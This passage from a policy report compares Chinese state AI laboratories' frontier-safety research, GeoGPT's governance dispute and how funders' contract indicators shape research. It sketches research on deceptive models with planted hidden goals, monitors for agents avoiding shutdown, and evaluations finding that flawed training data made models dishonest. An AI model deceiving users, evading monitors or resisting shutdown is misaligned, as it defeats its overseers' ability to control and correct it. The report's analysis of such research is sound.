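The project made several changes before GeoGPT opened to the public in April 2025. John Ludden, a past president of the IUGS and a co-chair of GeoGPT's new governance committee, described some of them in *GeoGPT: An Update*. In *GeoGPT: Concerns remain*, Cleverley welcomed the changes but argued that they fell short. Cleverley also raised further questions about users' data in *GeoGPT: Data Security Risks*.

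| Objection | What the project changed | What critics still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers had no sources | GeoGPT began to cite individual articles | Citations do not reveal everything the models learned from |
| Qwen's political limits could affect answers | Users abroad could choose American or French base models on servers in Singapore | The application still filtered some answers |
| Outsiders could not inspect the training data | The laboratory published a list of 280,000 open-access articles | It did not release the articles as a dataset, or the 89,000 question-and-answer pairs used in training |
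| The terms gave the laboratory permanent rights to users' prompts | The laboratory removed the clause in 2025 | Chinese law still governed the service |

The laboratory also set up the governance committee, in December 2024. Its seven members come from countries including the United States, Britain, France and Brazil. According to *GeoGPT* (House, 2025), the committee's approach draws on ethical principles from UNESCO and the OECD and includes assessments of risk and bias. The committee reports to an executive committee that includes Wang.

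The committee's limits became clear in February 2026, when the laboratory published a risk assessment of GeoGPT. One example was a question about the "50 cent party", a nickname for people paid to post comments supporting the Chinese government. The model's original answer referred to foreign newspapers, human-rights groups and a peer-reviewed study of Chinese censorship, but a filter replaced all of it with a refusal.

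Committee members said they did not understand the risk assessment well enough to endorse it. They agreed that users abroad should receive a good answer to such questions, subject to the laws of their own countries. The executive team promised only that it would not "arbitrarily" block questions unless they broke "sovereign laws", and did not specify which country's laws it meant. In the same month, new terms of reference removed the committee's oversight role and made its advice non-binding. In July 2026, official publicity such as Xinhua Silk Road's *A "Smart Key" Helps Unravel the Mysteries of Earth* (2026) still described the committee as overseeing ethical compliance.

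This account of the filter and the committee comes from Cleverley and colleagues, and Cleverley has been a party to the dispute from the start. But they base it on documents the project published, and they acknowledge that the laboratory disclosed more than most comparable platforms do.

GeoGPT spread despite the dispute. Xinhua Silk Road reported that 55,000 researchers in 145 countries and regions used it. In one project, GeoGPT helped turn nearly 30,000 pages of a reference work on fossils into a database.

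### Why the dispute was about trust

Geoscientists wanted to know where GeoGPT's answers came from, whether a government had influenced them, and what would happen to the maps and data they uploaded, some of which might show where to find oil or important minerals. None of the main complaints was that GeoGPT could help someone build a weapon or that people might lose control of it.

The critics asked the laboratory to release its models, training data and software so that others could check them for bias and run them independently. Frontier-safety researchers might recommend a different remedy, because if a model could help with a serious attack, releasing everything would make the attack easier. GeoGPT could therefore meet every demand for openness and still need separate tests for misuse.

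The project included some safety training. In the last of three stages, its developers used examples chosen to "reduce risky outputs". This training and the risk assessment are more safety work than Peng Cheng reported for its largest language model, but it is unclear how much of the work concerned severe harm. The refusal about the "50 cent party" is content control, and the laboratory listed it as a matter of both regulation and harmful content.

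### Security, ethics and Zhejiang University

Zhejiang Lab's earlier security work, like Peng Cheng's, included a cyber range. Its current security work is harder to establish. *GeoGPT* (Xiang, 2025) lists an affiliation with the laboratory's "Research center for data hub and security" but is about extracting data on fossils, so the centre's name is a poor guide to how much security research it does. The laboratory may still work on systems that can resist an attacker who has already got inside, but this is unconfirmed.

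GeoGPT's committee is the laboratory's clearest contribution to ethics, and the March 2026 slides also mention work on international standards. The province has not obviously asked for more. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, under the province's AI policy of January 2024 a provincial ethics committee was to strengthen research on ethics and safety rules and review work in important fields. The newsletter's summary mentions no task for Zhejiang Lab, and contrasts the policy with others that put more emphasis on alignment research and testing.

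Zhejiang University is more active in model safety than Zhejiang Lab. It was listed first on the two papers about fine-tuning in Concordia AI's spring 2026 sample. In 2025 the university worked with Huawei on a safety-tuned version of a DeepSeek model. Whether the tuning addressed severe harms or only prohibited content is unconfirmed.

Whether Zhejiang Lab took part in the DeepSeek project is also unconfirmed. The laboratory and the university can work closely together and still have separate responsibilities. In DDE's records, for example, the laboratory "owns and operates GeoGPT" while the university "manages the DDE Platform". If the university handled the DeepSeek project without the laboratory, this would fit the explanation that Zhejiang Lab leaves safety research to others, but it would not show that the two had agreed to divide the work.

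### Whether scientific models need safety research

How much a scientific mission reduces the relevance of frontier safety depends on the field. A model used to study exploding stars is almost useless to someone planning an attack, but a biology or chemistry model that helps to design a medicine may also help to design a toxin. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools could be misused.

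That figure does not describe Zhejiang Lab's own models. It is unconfirmed which biology or chemistry models the laboratory has built, or how much of either subject its 021 model covers. But a general science model would be of limited use without biology and chemistry, so the laboratory would have good reason to test 021 for misuse before releasing it.

The three versions of GeoGPT that the laboratory has released for download each have at least 70 billion parameters and come from general language models, so they probably meet Concordia AI's threshold for frontier models. Training such a model on geology does not erase the information it already contains about chemistry or computer networks. It can also weaken the original developer's safeguards, the problem that the two Zhejiang University papers address.

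The laboratory could check for this by giving the same dangerous requests to a base model and its GeoGPT version, then comparing how often each complied. Whether its risk assessment included such a test is unconfirmed. The added danger may be small, since anyone can download the base models and retrain them. The test would still require few resources, and a paper on the results could count as frontier-safety research without diverting the laboratory from its scientific mission.

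## What the funders pay for and measure

Both laboratories could afford small safety studies, but whether their staff had a reason to do them depends partly on who funds the laboratories and what those funders expect. Most of the budgets are not public, though national, provincial and city funders publish their terms for funding research.

### Who pays, and how much

In Zhejiang Lab's founding notice, the Zhejiang Provincial Government placed the director under a council and promised "performance management". It did not specify the total funding or how much it, Zhejiang University and Alibaba would each contribute. By 2023, Yicai Global described the province as the laboratory's sponsor and the university as its co-organiser, which leaves Alibaba's later contribution unclear.

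The closest public figure for Zhejiang Lab's funding covers the whole province. Zhejiang budgeted 5.522 billion yuan (about $770 million) for major research platforms in its economic policy for 2025, according to the technology news site Laoyaoba. Zhejiang Lab presumably shares this money with other institutes, including the four laboratories it helped to found, but its share is unconfirmed.

Even less is public about Peng Cheng Laboratory. Guangdong and Shenzhen founded it, and the central government probably gives it tasks and may pay for them. In its 2026 budget, Shenzhen's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) lists building national, provincial and city research institutions among its duties. But there is no confirmed figure for what Peng Cheng receives from the city, the province or Beijing.

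Neither laboratory looks short of money. Peng Cheng is building Cloud Brain III, and one centre at Zhejiang Lab has about 220 full-time staff. The conditions attached to their funding are therefore more likely than the amount to explain why they publish little safety research.

### What Zhejiang expects of its institutes

Zhejiang has set numerical targets for its science since at least 2018, when the provincial government aimed to have about 10 internationally competitive research platforms, 100 landmark results and 100 leading companies within five years. The 2025 policy set a target of another 100 landmark results, which it described as taking technology from "1 to 10" or "10 to 100". This means developing and spreading an invention that already exists, so a study showing that a model deceives its users might not qualify.

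The 2025 policy also announced a system for evaluating major research platforms and deciding which to support or eliminate. The province's scoring method is unconfirmed, as are the criteria that Guangdong and Shenzhen apply to Peng Cheng. But a laboratory that could lose its support has good reason to produce results that officials will recognise.

In September 2025, the Zhejiang Provincial Government issued rules for ordinary provincial grants. Under these rules, officials set numerical targets for research tasks at the start of each year and evaluate them at the end, and the results affect whether support continues. A major technology project can receive up to 10 million yuan from the province, compared with 1 million for the largest natural science grants and 300,000 for policy studies. The rules do not mention Zhejiang Lab, whose core budget may follow different rules.

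Zhejiang Lab also gives grants to outside researchers. Under its September 2022 rules, each grant is worth at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) and lasts one or two years. "Special" grants must serve the laboratory's major research tasks, while "general" grants support exploratory and theoretical work in its main fields, which included AI. The laboratory could therefore have used a general grant to pay a university group to study deceptive models, but no such grant is known.

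### How a research contract works

National research contracts show in more detail what a Chinese funder can ask for. The Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) published calls for proposals for its programme on governing cyberspace in *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) and *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南*. A separate national cybersecurity project has issued at least three calls. None of the three calls examined here lists winners, and neither laboratory is known to have won these contracts.

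A project in the cyberspace programme goes through five steps:

1. The ministry publishes a list of topics. Each comes with a description of the research and a set of assessment indicators (考核指标), the measurable targets against which reviewers will judge the finished project.
2. Teams apply for a topic. They must promise to cover all the research and meet every indicator, although the 2023 call exempted young scientists from covering everything.
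3. The winning team signs a contract that sets out its tasks. For most applied projects, the team must also find money from other sources to match the state's.
4. The team does the work, usually within three years. The ministry may pay in stages and check progress before it continues.
5. Experts assess the results, an independent organisation tests them, or the intended users try them out.

One contract in the 2023 call was much stricter. It offered up to 22 million yuan for a system to protect the control networks of China's oil and gas pipelines. The team had to sign a pledge named after the oath of a military commander, and the ministry would check its progress after one year and after two. A team that failed through lack of effort would have the failure entered in its official integrity record. Few scientists would accept these terms for research with an unpredictable outcome.

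The calls also limit each project leader or key member to two projects, running or proposed, across the main national programmes. In 2022 a leader also had to spend at least six months a year on the project. A senior scientist at either laboratory who already had two such projects could not have added a third on AI safety, even if money was available for it.

### A worked example from the cybersecurity project

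The first topic in the cybersecurity project's third call is about keeping power and police networks running during an intense attack by another state. The single winning team would have three years to meet more than a dozen indicators. Three of them show how the form works:

- The system must infer what attackers are doing with at least 95% accuracy. If testers replayed 1,000 known attack steps, it would have to identify at least 950.
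- The system must support a network of decoys with at least 120 simulated nodes. A reviewer could simply count them.
- The system must recover at least 10 terabytes of data within 30 minutes. That requires an average speed of about 5.6 gigabytes a second.

The team must also demonstrate the system in at least five important settings and raise at least four yuan elsewhere for every yuan it gets from the central government. The Ministry of Public Security helps manage the topic, so the police, who are among the intended users, have a say in the work.

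The call allows the indicators to change as technology develops, but they still specify what a team must build and how reviewers will test it. A power company has an obvious reason to help pay for such a system. A team would have more trouble finding a partner willing to cover four-fifths of the cost of a study on whether AI models resist shutdown, although a large AI developer might. Other topics in the call require less matching money, as little as one yuan for each yuan from the state, and the 2022 call required none for basic research.

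### Which results count

The two cyberspace calls and the cybersecurity call contain 55 topics in total. These calls and the provincial and laboratory rules show which results funders reward.

| Measure | How funders use it |
|---|---|
| Major tasks | Zhejiang Lab's special grants must serve them |
| Working systems | Most topics set minimum speeds, sizes or accuracy rates |
| Industrial use | Most applied topics require a demonstration or trial |
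| Technical standards | About 20 of the 55 topics require a draft or proposal |
| Patents | Four of the 55 topics set a number, from one to ten |
| Prizes | Zhejiang's top science prize is worth 5 million yuan |
| Talent | Zhejiang budgeted 1.785 billion yuan for recruitment and training in 2025 |
| Papers | None of the 55 topics sets a number |

The last row matters because surveys of frontier safety count papers, and a team could fulfil any of these contracts without publishing one. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Peng Cheng's staff publish regularly on network security, where contracts of this kind are common. Researchers evidently write papers about their funded work even when the funder doesn't ask for them, so what they publish depends heavily on which topics receive money.

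### Writing deception and loss of control as indicators

Much frontier-safety research would fit the form of a Chinese research contract, but it can be hard to express as a target. Nobody knows in advance how often a future model will deceive its users, and a study that finds no deception may be as valuable as one that finds a lot.

The Ministry of Science and Technology came close to funding frontier-safety research in 2022, when it called for proposals on the safety of AI algorithms. The chosen team had to build a set of tools that could detect at least 100 methods of attack with at least 90% accuracy, and a sandbox (a closed test environment) for monitoring algorithms as they ran. It had to run its experiments on a Chinese-made supercomputer of about 1,000 petaflops. Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain II was such a machine, so the laboratory was well placed to take part, but whether it did is unconfirmed.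 The research topic mostly concerned AI security and the algorithms behind internet services. The call appeared by April of that year, before ChatGPT, and did not mention deception or loss of control.

A similar topic on deceptive models could require a team to train 50 models, half of them with a hidden goal, and build a tool that identifies at least 90% of the deceptive ones. Because the researchers would have planted the goals themselves, they would know which models were deceptive and could calculate a detection rate. For loss of control, a team could build a test suite of 200 tasks in which an AI agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. The indicators could include how often a monitor detects an attempt to avoid shutdown and how quickly it stops the agent. The 2023 pipeline contract already sets a similar time limit, requiring its system to raise an alarm or isolate an attack within 200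 milliseconds.

Such numbers would need to be chosen carefully. The third cybersecurity call requires one system to recognise and block "abnormal behaviour" by large models with more than 90% accuracy. If only one action in 100 were abnormal, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. It would be better to set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, as the same call does for its topic on internet routing.

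Even then, a tool with a good score might not be useful. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 conversations with a model are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would find nine deceptive conversations and raise about 500 false alarms. A tool that finds goals planted by researchers might also miss deception that a model developed on its own. Reviewers could therefore approve a project that met every target but did little to make the most capable models safer.

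The need for measurable results is a smaller obstacle than the rule that teams can apply only for topics on the published list. Some questions would be hard to fit to measurable indicators, such as why deception appears during training or whether developers should build a certain kind of system at all. But the ministry has written indicators for very abstract work. A 2023 topic on the mathematical foundations of privacy technology required a complete theory, checks on at least five industrial technologies, one patent and two technical reports.

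Getting a new topic onto the list could also disadvantage the scientist who argued for it. Experts who help write a call generally cannot apply to it, so a researcher who persuaded the ministry to add deceptive models as a topic would probably have to let someone else lead the work.

### How many topics concern frontier safety

The bureau in Shenzhen publishes its own priorities for industrial research, most recently in *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划重点支持方向*. The list covers 12 fields, from chips and batteries to farming. Neither this list nor the three national calls include a topic devoted to frontier safety.

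| List | Topics | State money | Devoted to frontier safety | Closest topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing cyberspace, 2022 | 26 | 366 million yuan | 0 | Safety assessment of AI algorithms |
| Governing cyberspace, 2023 | 19 | 228 million yuan | 0 | Protecting self-driving systems |
| Cybersecurity project, third call | 10 | Not stated | 0 | Cloud security, including abnormal behaviour by large models |
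| Shenzhen industrial research, 2026 | 94 | Not stated | 0 | Algorithms and models, including "model safety and evaluation" |

The call has only 18 numbered topics, so the count for 2023 assumes that the pipeline contract is the 19th task. The call's six topics on online harms and content include tracing hidden criminal networks, predicting how opinions spread and working out what groups of social media users intend. The ministry was willing to pay for research on the dangers of new technology, but its main concerns were crime, public opinion and attacks on infrastructure.

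Five of the ten topics in the third cybersecurity call involve large models. Three use them as tools to find flaws in software, prove that code is correct or trace attacks on space networks. A fourth is about protecting the data that people use with a model. Only the fifth, on cloud security, covers a model's own behaviour as a possible danger, in one indicator that uses the word "abnormal" without defining it. The term could cover a model that resists its operators, but most of the topic is about protecting data.

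Shenzhen's list leaves slightly more room for frontier-safety research. "Model safety and evaluation" could include tests for dangerous capabilities, and the same entry supports research on explaining how models work. The next entry supports AI agents that learn independently and "self-evolve". It mentions network security and privacy for agents, but not how people would keep control of an agent that improves itself. Gao Wen's co-authored article had raised the danger of losing such control in 2021.

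The zeros in the table are good evidence about these programmes but weaker evidence about Chinese funding as a whole. Three of the four lists are about cyberspace, and the fourth is meant to help industry. China also has a national programme for new-generation AI, which would be a more natural place for alignment research. The third call covers only its "open" category, so there may also be classified topics. Both laboratories also receive money from their founders, so it is unclear how much of either one's income comes from competitive contracts.

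### Public money for AI safety

Some public money in China reaches frontier-safety research. National and city science funders provided part of Yang Yaodong's project funding. Most of the country's key groups in the field are at universities, which depend heavily on the state. The field would have struggled to grow so rapidly since 2023 without public support, even if much of that support came through general grants.

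Dedicated funding is harder to trace. The budget of Shenzhen's new joint laboratory for generative AI is unconfirmed, as is the amount the central government and the cities spent on AI safety research in 2025 and 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 included "AI safety funding" among its topics.

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab are not publicly known to have applied for AI safety funding. The funders' choices would be the main obstacle if the laboratories had applied and were turned down, but if they never applied although suitable money was available, the cause would more likely be their own priorities or a lack of qualified staff.

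Other state institutions under pressure to deliver practical results have published safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similarly practical mission and runs a large safety programme, and researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and China Mobile have published safety papers. The exact rules for these institutions may differ from those for Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab, but all of them serve a state that wants useful technology. The funders' measures can explain why frontier safety was not an obvious choice for the two laboratories, but they do not show that the laboratories were unable to choose it.

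## Shanghai AI Laboratory as the comparison

Shanghai AI Laboratory works under many of the same conditions as Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, but it has become one of China's most active centres of frontier-safety research. The state backs it and expects practical results. *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文* (范 and 江, 2026), an interview with the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, called the lab a national strategic science and technology force, much as Shenzhen's mayor had described Peng Cheng. The lab's computing power is unconfirmed, but it must have needed a great many AI processors to train Intern-S1-Pro, its trillion-parameter model.

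Shanghai AI Laboratory's interests also overlap with Zhejiang Lab's. In that July 2026 interview, Zhou was promoting a platform that takes scientists from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. Shanghai AI Laboratory had just run a forum on AI and science under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology. 龙 and 王 (2026) report in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* that Zhou's keynote there contrasted AI's fast progress in programming with its slow progress in scientific discovery. The forum also covered frontier safety, so an institute can turn towards science without dropping the subject.

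### What the laboratory has published on safety

IAPS described the first three of these items in its 2024 review. The others came later.

- FLAMES (November 2023) tests how well models answering in Chinese follow human values, including Chinese ones such as harmony.
- PsySafe (January 2024) examines how "dark triad" traits, such as narcissism, can make groups of AI agents dangerous.
- SALAD-Bench (February 2024) tests how models respond to requests involving weapons, cyberattacks, toxic content and manipulation.
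- The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025), written with Concordia AI, advises developers on how to identify, measure and limit severe risks.
- An evaluation published the same month applies the framework to 18 models.
- SafeWork-R1 (July 2025) is a reasoning model that the laboratory trained to become safer and more capable at the same time.
- An update to the evaluation (February 2026) tests 13 newer models and tries out defences.

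*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) first defined outcomes that nobody should tolerate, which it called red lines. It then set yellow lines at the concrete threats that could lead to those outcomes. For each threat, the evaluation considered where people would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities the model would need. A model that crossed no line was fit for ordinary use with monitoring. Crossing a yellow line called for stronger protection, and crossing a red line meant suspending the model's development or use.

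None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Newer models tended to get worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between agents.

The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) expanded the test of autonomous cyberattacks to 32 simulated environments. It also had AI agents capture flags on closed systems, much as human teams do in the Pengcheng Cup. The agents solved easy and moderate challenges quickly but failed at those that required long plans, and they seldom recovered from their own errors. Shanghai published this test, although Peng Cheng had simulated networks and years of experience running such contests.

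Other results concerned loss of control. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training data with only 1% to 5% flawed examples could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reminding agents to act safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working. The tests ended on 31 January 2026, so they are already dated. In August, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold.

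Shanghai AI Laboratory tested other developers' models for dangers in both rounds, but did not include any of its own.

*SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that the laboratory trained using reinforcement learning in stages, with several automatic checkers assessing its answers on safety and other qualities. Users can also correct the model's written reasoning by editing it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* expresses doubt that this amounts to a new kind of safe AI, because the method resembles the usual training of leading language models. It also describes most of the other SafeWork projects, such as checking code written by AI, as less relevant to severe risks.

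The outside observers Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) thought more highly of the evaluation. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they called it a significant step forward because earlier Chinese tests had paid limited attention to deception or weapons. The laboratory also used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software. But Elmgren et al. still considered Chinese work of this kind far less mature than its American and British equivalents.

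Concordia AI helped write the framework, one of Shanghai AI Laboratory's best-known safety documents, and also produces the paper counts in which the laboratory stands out, so the comparison warrants some caution. But favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Concordia's rule for counting papers is fairly mechanical and Elmgren and colleagues also single out the laboratory.

### Who started the work

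The laboratory turned to safety in the winter of 2023 to 2024. FLAMES came first, but it partly tests for acceptable content. SALAD-Bench is the clearer starting point for research on severe harm because it includes biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

Zhou presented his main idea about safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He was director by then, though the exact date of his appointment is unconfirmed. He had spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and had led AI research at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. He has said that he had been thinking about AGI since 2016, but his public comments on safety are more recent.

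Zhou calls this idea the "AI-45° Law". On a graph with an AI system's performance on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis, the line rises at 45 degrees if both improve equally. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) explains that the line may deviate from 45 degrees briefly but should not stay above or below it for long, since either would hold back development.

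The law doesn't work as a measurement because neither axis has an agreed unit, so stretching the graph can make a shallow line steeper. It has been more useful politically, as a way to present safety as part of progress while also warning against too much caution. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, praised it at the 2025 conference as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking.

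FLAMES, PsySafe and SALAD-Bench all preceded the speech, so researchers at the laboratory had begun working on safety before it. Some of them continued. Jing Shao, who co-wrote PsySafe, was also a corresponding author of the 2026 evaluation, and Yan Teng worked on both FLAMES and SafeWork-R1. If Zhou arrived shortly before the speech, he took over a group that was already publishing on safety.

The laboratory's later work was larger and better organised. According to Xinhua Silk Road, by August 2025 it had tested nearly 100 models on a "security sandbox" and trained more than 200 Shanghai companies. Only part of this was frontier safety, because the tests covered hallucinations as well as security; one trick question was about a desert that does not exist. The laboratory also has a dedicated unit, the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. A Tsinghua University publications page credits the center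 with the 2025 evaluation.

Zhou probably deserves much of the credit for this growth, though not for the start. It is hard to be more exact because Chinese frontier-safety research as a whole grew rapidly over the same period. Without the laboratory's share of papers in early 2024, nobody can tell whether the laboratory's output grew faster than the field's.

Zhou's account of how the laboratory is run suggests one way management could help. In the 2026 interview, he described a centre where young researchers can propose unusual ideas without writing a long application. The centre gives those it selects extra computing power and staff, and counts a project that proves an idea wrong as a success. That is very different from a state contract requiring a system to reach 95% accuracy. But Zhou was describing his own institution to journalists, and it is unconfirmed when the centre opened or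 whether any safety project has used it.

### The three laboratories side by side

All three directors showed some public interest in AI risk in 2024. Zhou and Gao Wen, Peng Cheng's director and a co-author of the 2021 article, took part in a forum on frontier safety that Concordia AI hosted on 5 July. Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab signed the Manhattan Declaration, which called for global cooperation on AI safety risks. Wang has also argued that countries should discuss the development of AI within a framework of risk, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

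| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Zhejiang Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Technical breakthroughs and support for the AI industry | Networks, cyberspace and computing power | Computing, and increasingly scientific AI |
| Director's public position | Regular warnings about the gap between safety and capability | Co-wrote the 2021 article and joined the 2024 forum | Signed the 2024 declaration |
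| Dedicated safety staff | Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI | No known unit | No known unit, but a governance committee for GeoGPT |
| Large models released | The Intern series | PanGu-α and Peng Cheng Mind | GeoGPT, built on other developers' models |
| Platform for evaluating models | OpenCompass and the security sandbox | None known, although it has an AI range | None known |
| Local policy | City leaders pair development with safety | Shenzhen's funding list includes "model safety and evaluation" | The province relies on an ethics committee |
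| Standards | Zhou chairs a national working group | Unconfirmed | Some work on international standards |
| Diplomacy | Part of CnAISDA's leadership, with regular talks abroad | Military links deter some partners | Wang sits on a UN scientific panel |

Several of Shanghai's advantages seem to result from its safety research. Zhou became chair of the national working group more than two years after FLAMES appeared, and foreign experts had reason to invite the laboratory to safety meetings because it had published on the subject. Such roles probably then bring in more staff and more work.

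OpenCompass is a more plausible cause. This widely used platform for testing language models dates from 2023, about when the safety work began. IAPS found that it included other groups' tests of models' truthfulness and resistance to attacks. A laboratory that already compares models on mathematics and coding can add questions about weapons with little extra work, and its staff know how to design and mark tests. Peng Cheng mainly provided computing time, so its engineers had more reason to measure how fast a model trained than how it behaved.

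The influence of local policy is harder to judge. In 2025 Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, told visiting experts that the city was coordinating development with safety, and an executive vice mayor opened the conference's first plenary session on safety. Both spoke well after the laboratory had started its safety research. The city created a separate institute for AI safety and governance in July 2024, which suggests early official interest, but SALAD-Bench had already appeared by then.

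The last row of the table shows that diplomatic roles are a poor guide to a lab's research. Wang was appointed in February 2026 as one of two Chinese members of the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, although Zhejiang Lab has published little on frontier safety. Members serve in a personal capacity. *AI Safety in China #26* describes both Chinese members as focused on applications, capacity-building and the governance of institutions.

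IAPS assessed Peng Cheng as a possible partner for foreign safety institutes, but gave Zhejiang Lab no chapter of its own. It noted that Gao was outspoken about severe accidents and credited Peng Cheng's researchers with some work related to AI safety. Its example, a 2023 paper on watermarks that help a model's owner recognise a stolen copy, is about AI security rather than frontier safety. IAPS judged that Peng Cheng's close links to the military made it less suitable for international work.

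### Whether anyone assigned safety to Shanghai

If officials had assigned frontier safety to Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab could have left it alone without neglecting their duties. It is unconfirmed whether any government document assigns the subject to the Shanghai laboratory or to an institute in Beijing. The order of events suggests that the Shanghai laboratory's role grew out of its early research. In late 2024, about a year after FLAMES, IAPS found that safety was not the laboratory's stated focus, and the laboratory received its formal responsibilities after that.

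The most important of these is at the standards committee TC260, which announced a working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026, with Zhou as chair. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing had handled most of the subject. The four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. None comes from Zhejiang Lab or from Peng Cheng, despite Peng Cheng's expertise in networks.

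At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for China to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could recognise one another's test results. TC260's priorities for 2026 were more ordinary, including the safety of AI agents, safeguards for models and the protection of personal data. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter discussed a third version of TC260's AI safety framework, but how much Zhou's group contributed to it is unconfirmed. As chair, Zhou has influence over what companies must do, but this does not put his laboratory in sole charge of research.

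CnAISDA's structure is also evidence against a formal division of labour. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, argue that the government backed a network of existing institutions partly to avoid naming a single winner. They drew on dozens of interviews, but this is their interpretation of the government's motives.

The institutions that do study frontier safety also duplicate one another's work. In February 2026, three of them released tests of severe AI risks. CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark on 10 February, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's updated evaluation is dated 15 February. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a third set of tests, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partners. Officials who had divided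 up the field would have had little reason to want all three. Shanghai was not Concordia AI's only partner on risk frameworks either. In November, Concordia worked with a company on a newer one for models that anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

An informal division of labor is more plausible. Managers at Peng Cheng could have looked at Shanghai's output and decided that their own staff would add little. But this can't explain why Peng Cheng published little safety research in 2023, when the field was tiny and had no established leader. Peng Cheng also trained large language models even though Baidu, Alibaba and others were doing the same. If it deferred to Shanghai on safety, its managers must have cared less about having a place in that field than about competing to build models.

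### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a second check

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) had most of what seems to have helped Shanghai. It is state-backed, develops large models and runs an evaluation platform, FlagEval, which includes some safety tests. Its long-time leader, Huang Tiejun, worried about advanced AI well before Zhou spoke publicly about it. BAAI's annual conferences in 2023 and 2024 each had a safety forum, and it helped host a Beijing meeting where Chinese and foreign scientists discussed catastrophic risks.

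But BAAI mainly brought people together, and IAPS recommended it for international cooperation, not for technical research. Some of its contribution to safety research may appear under other institutions' names, such as Yang Yaodong's work at Peking University. The Beijing frontier-risk tests of February 2026 came from a separate institute.

BAAI had a worried leader and an evaluation platform, but these were not enough to produce a large safety programme. The US Entity List was not the original cause either, because the US added BAAI only in March 2025. As with Peng Cheng, the listing came too late.

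Four institutes are too few to show which of the remaining differences matters most. Shanghai differs from the other two laboratories in nearly all eight rows of the table. It was also included because it stands out, so its distinctive features may not be causes. The best remaining candidate explanation is that Shanghai had a team already publishing on safety when its director began to champion it. Testing that would require following each laboratory over time and comparing how many people worked on safety, and how much computing power they had, before and after Zhou and Wang took charge.
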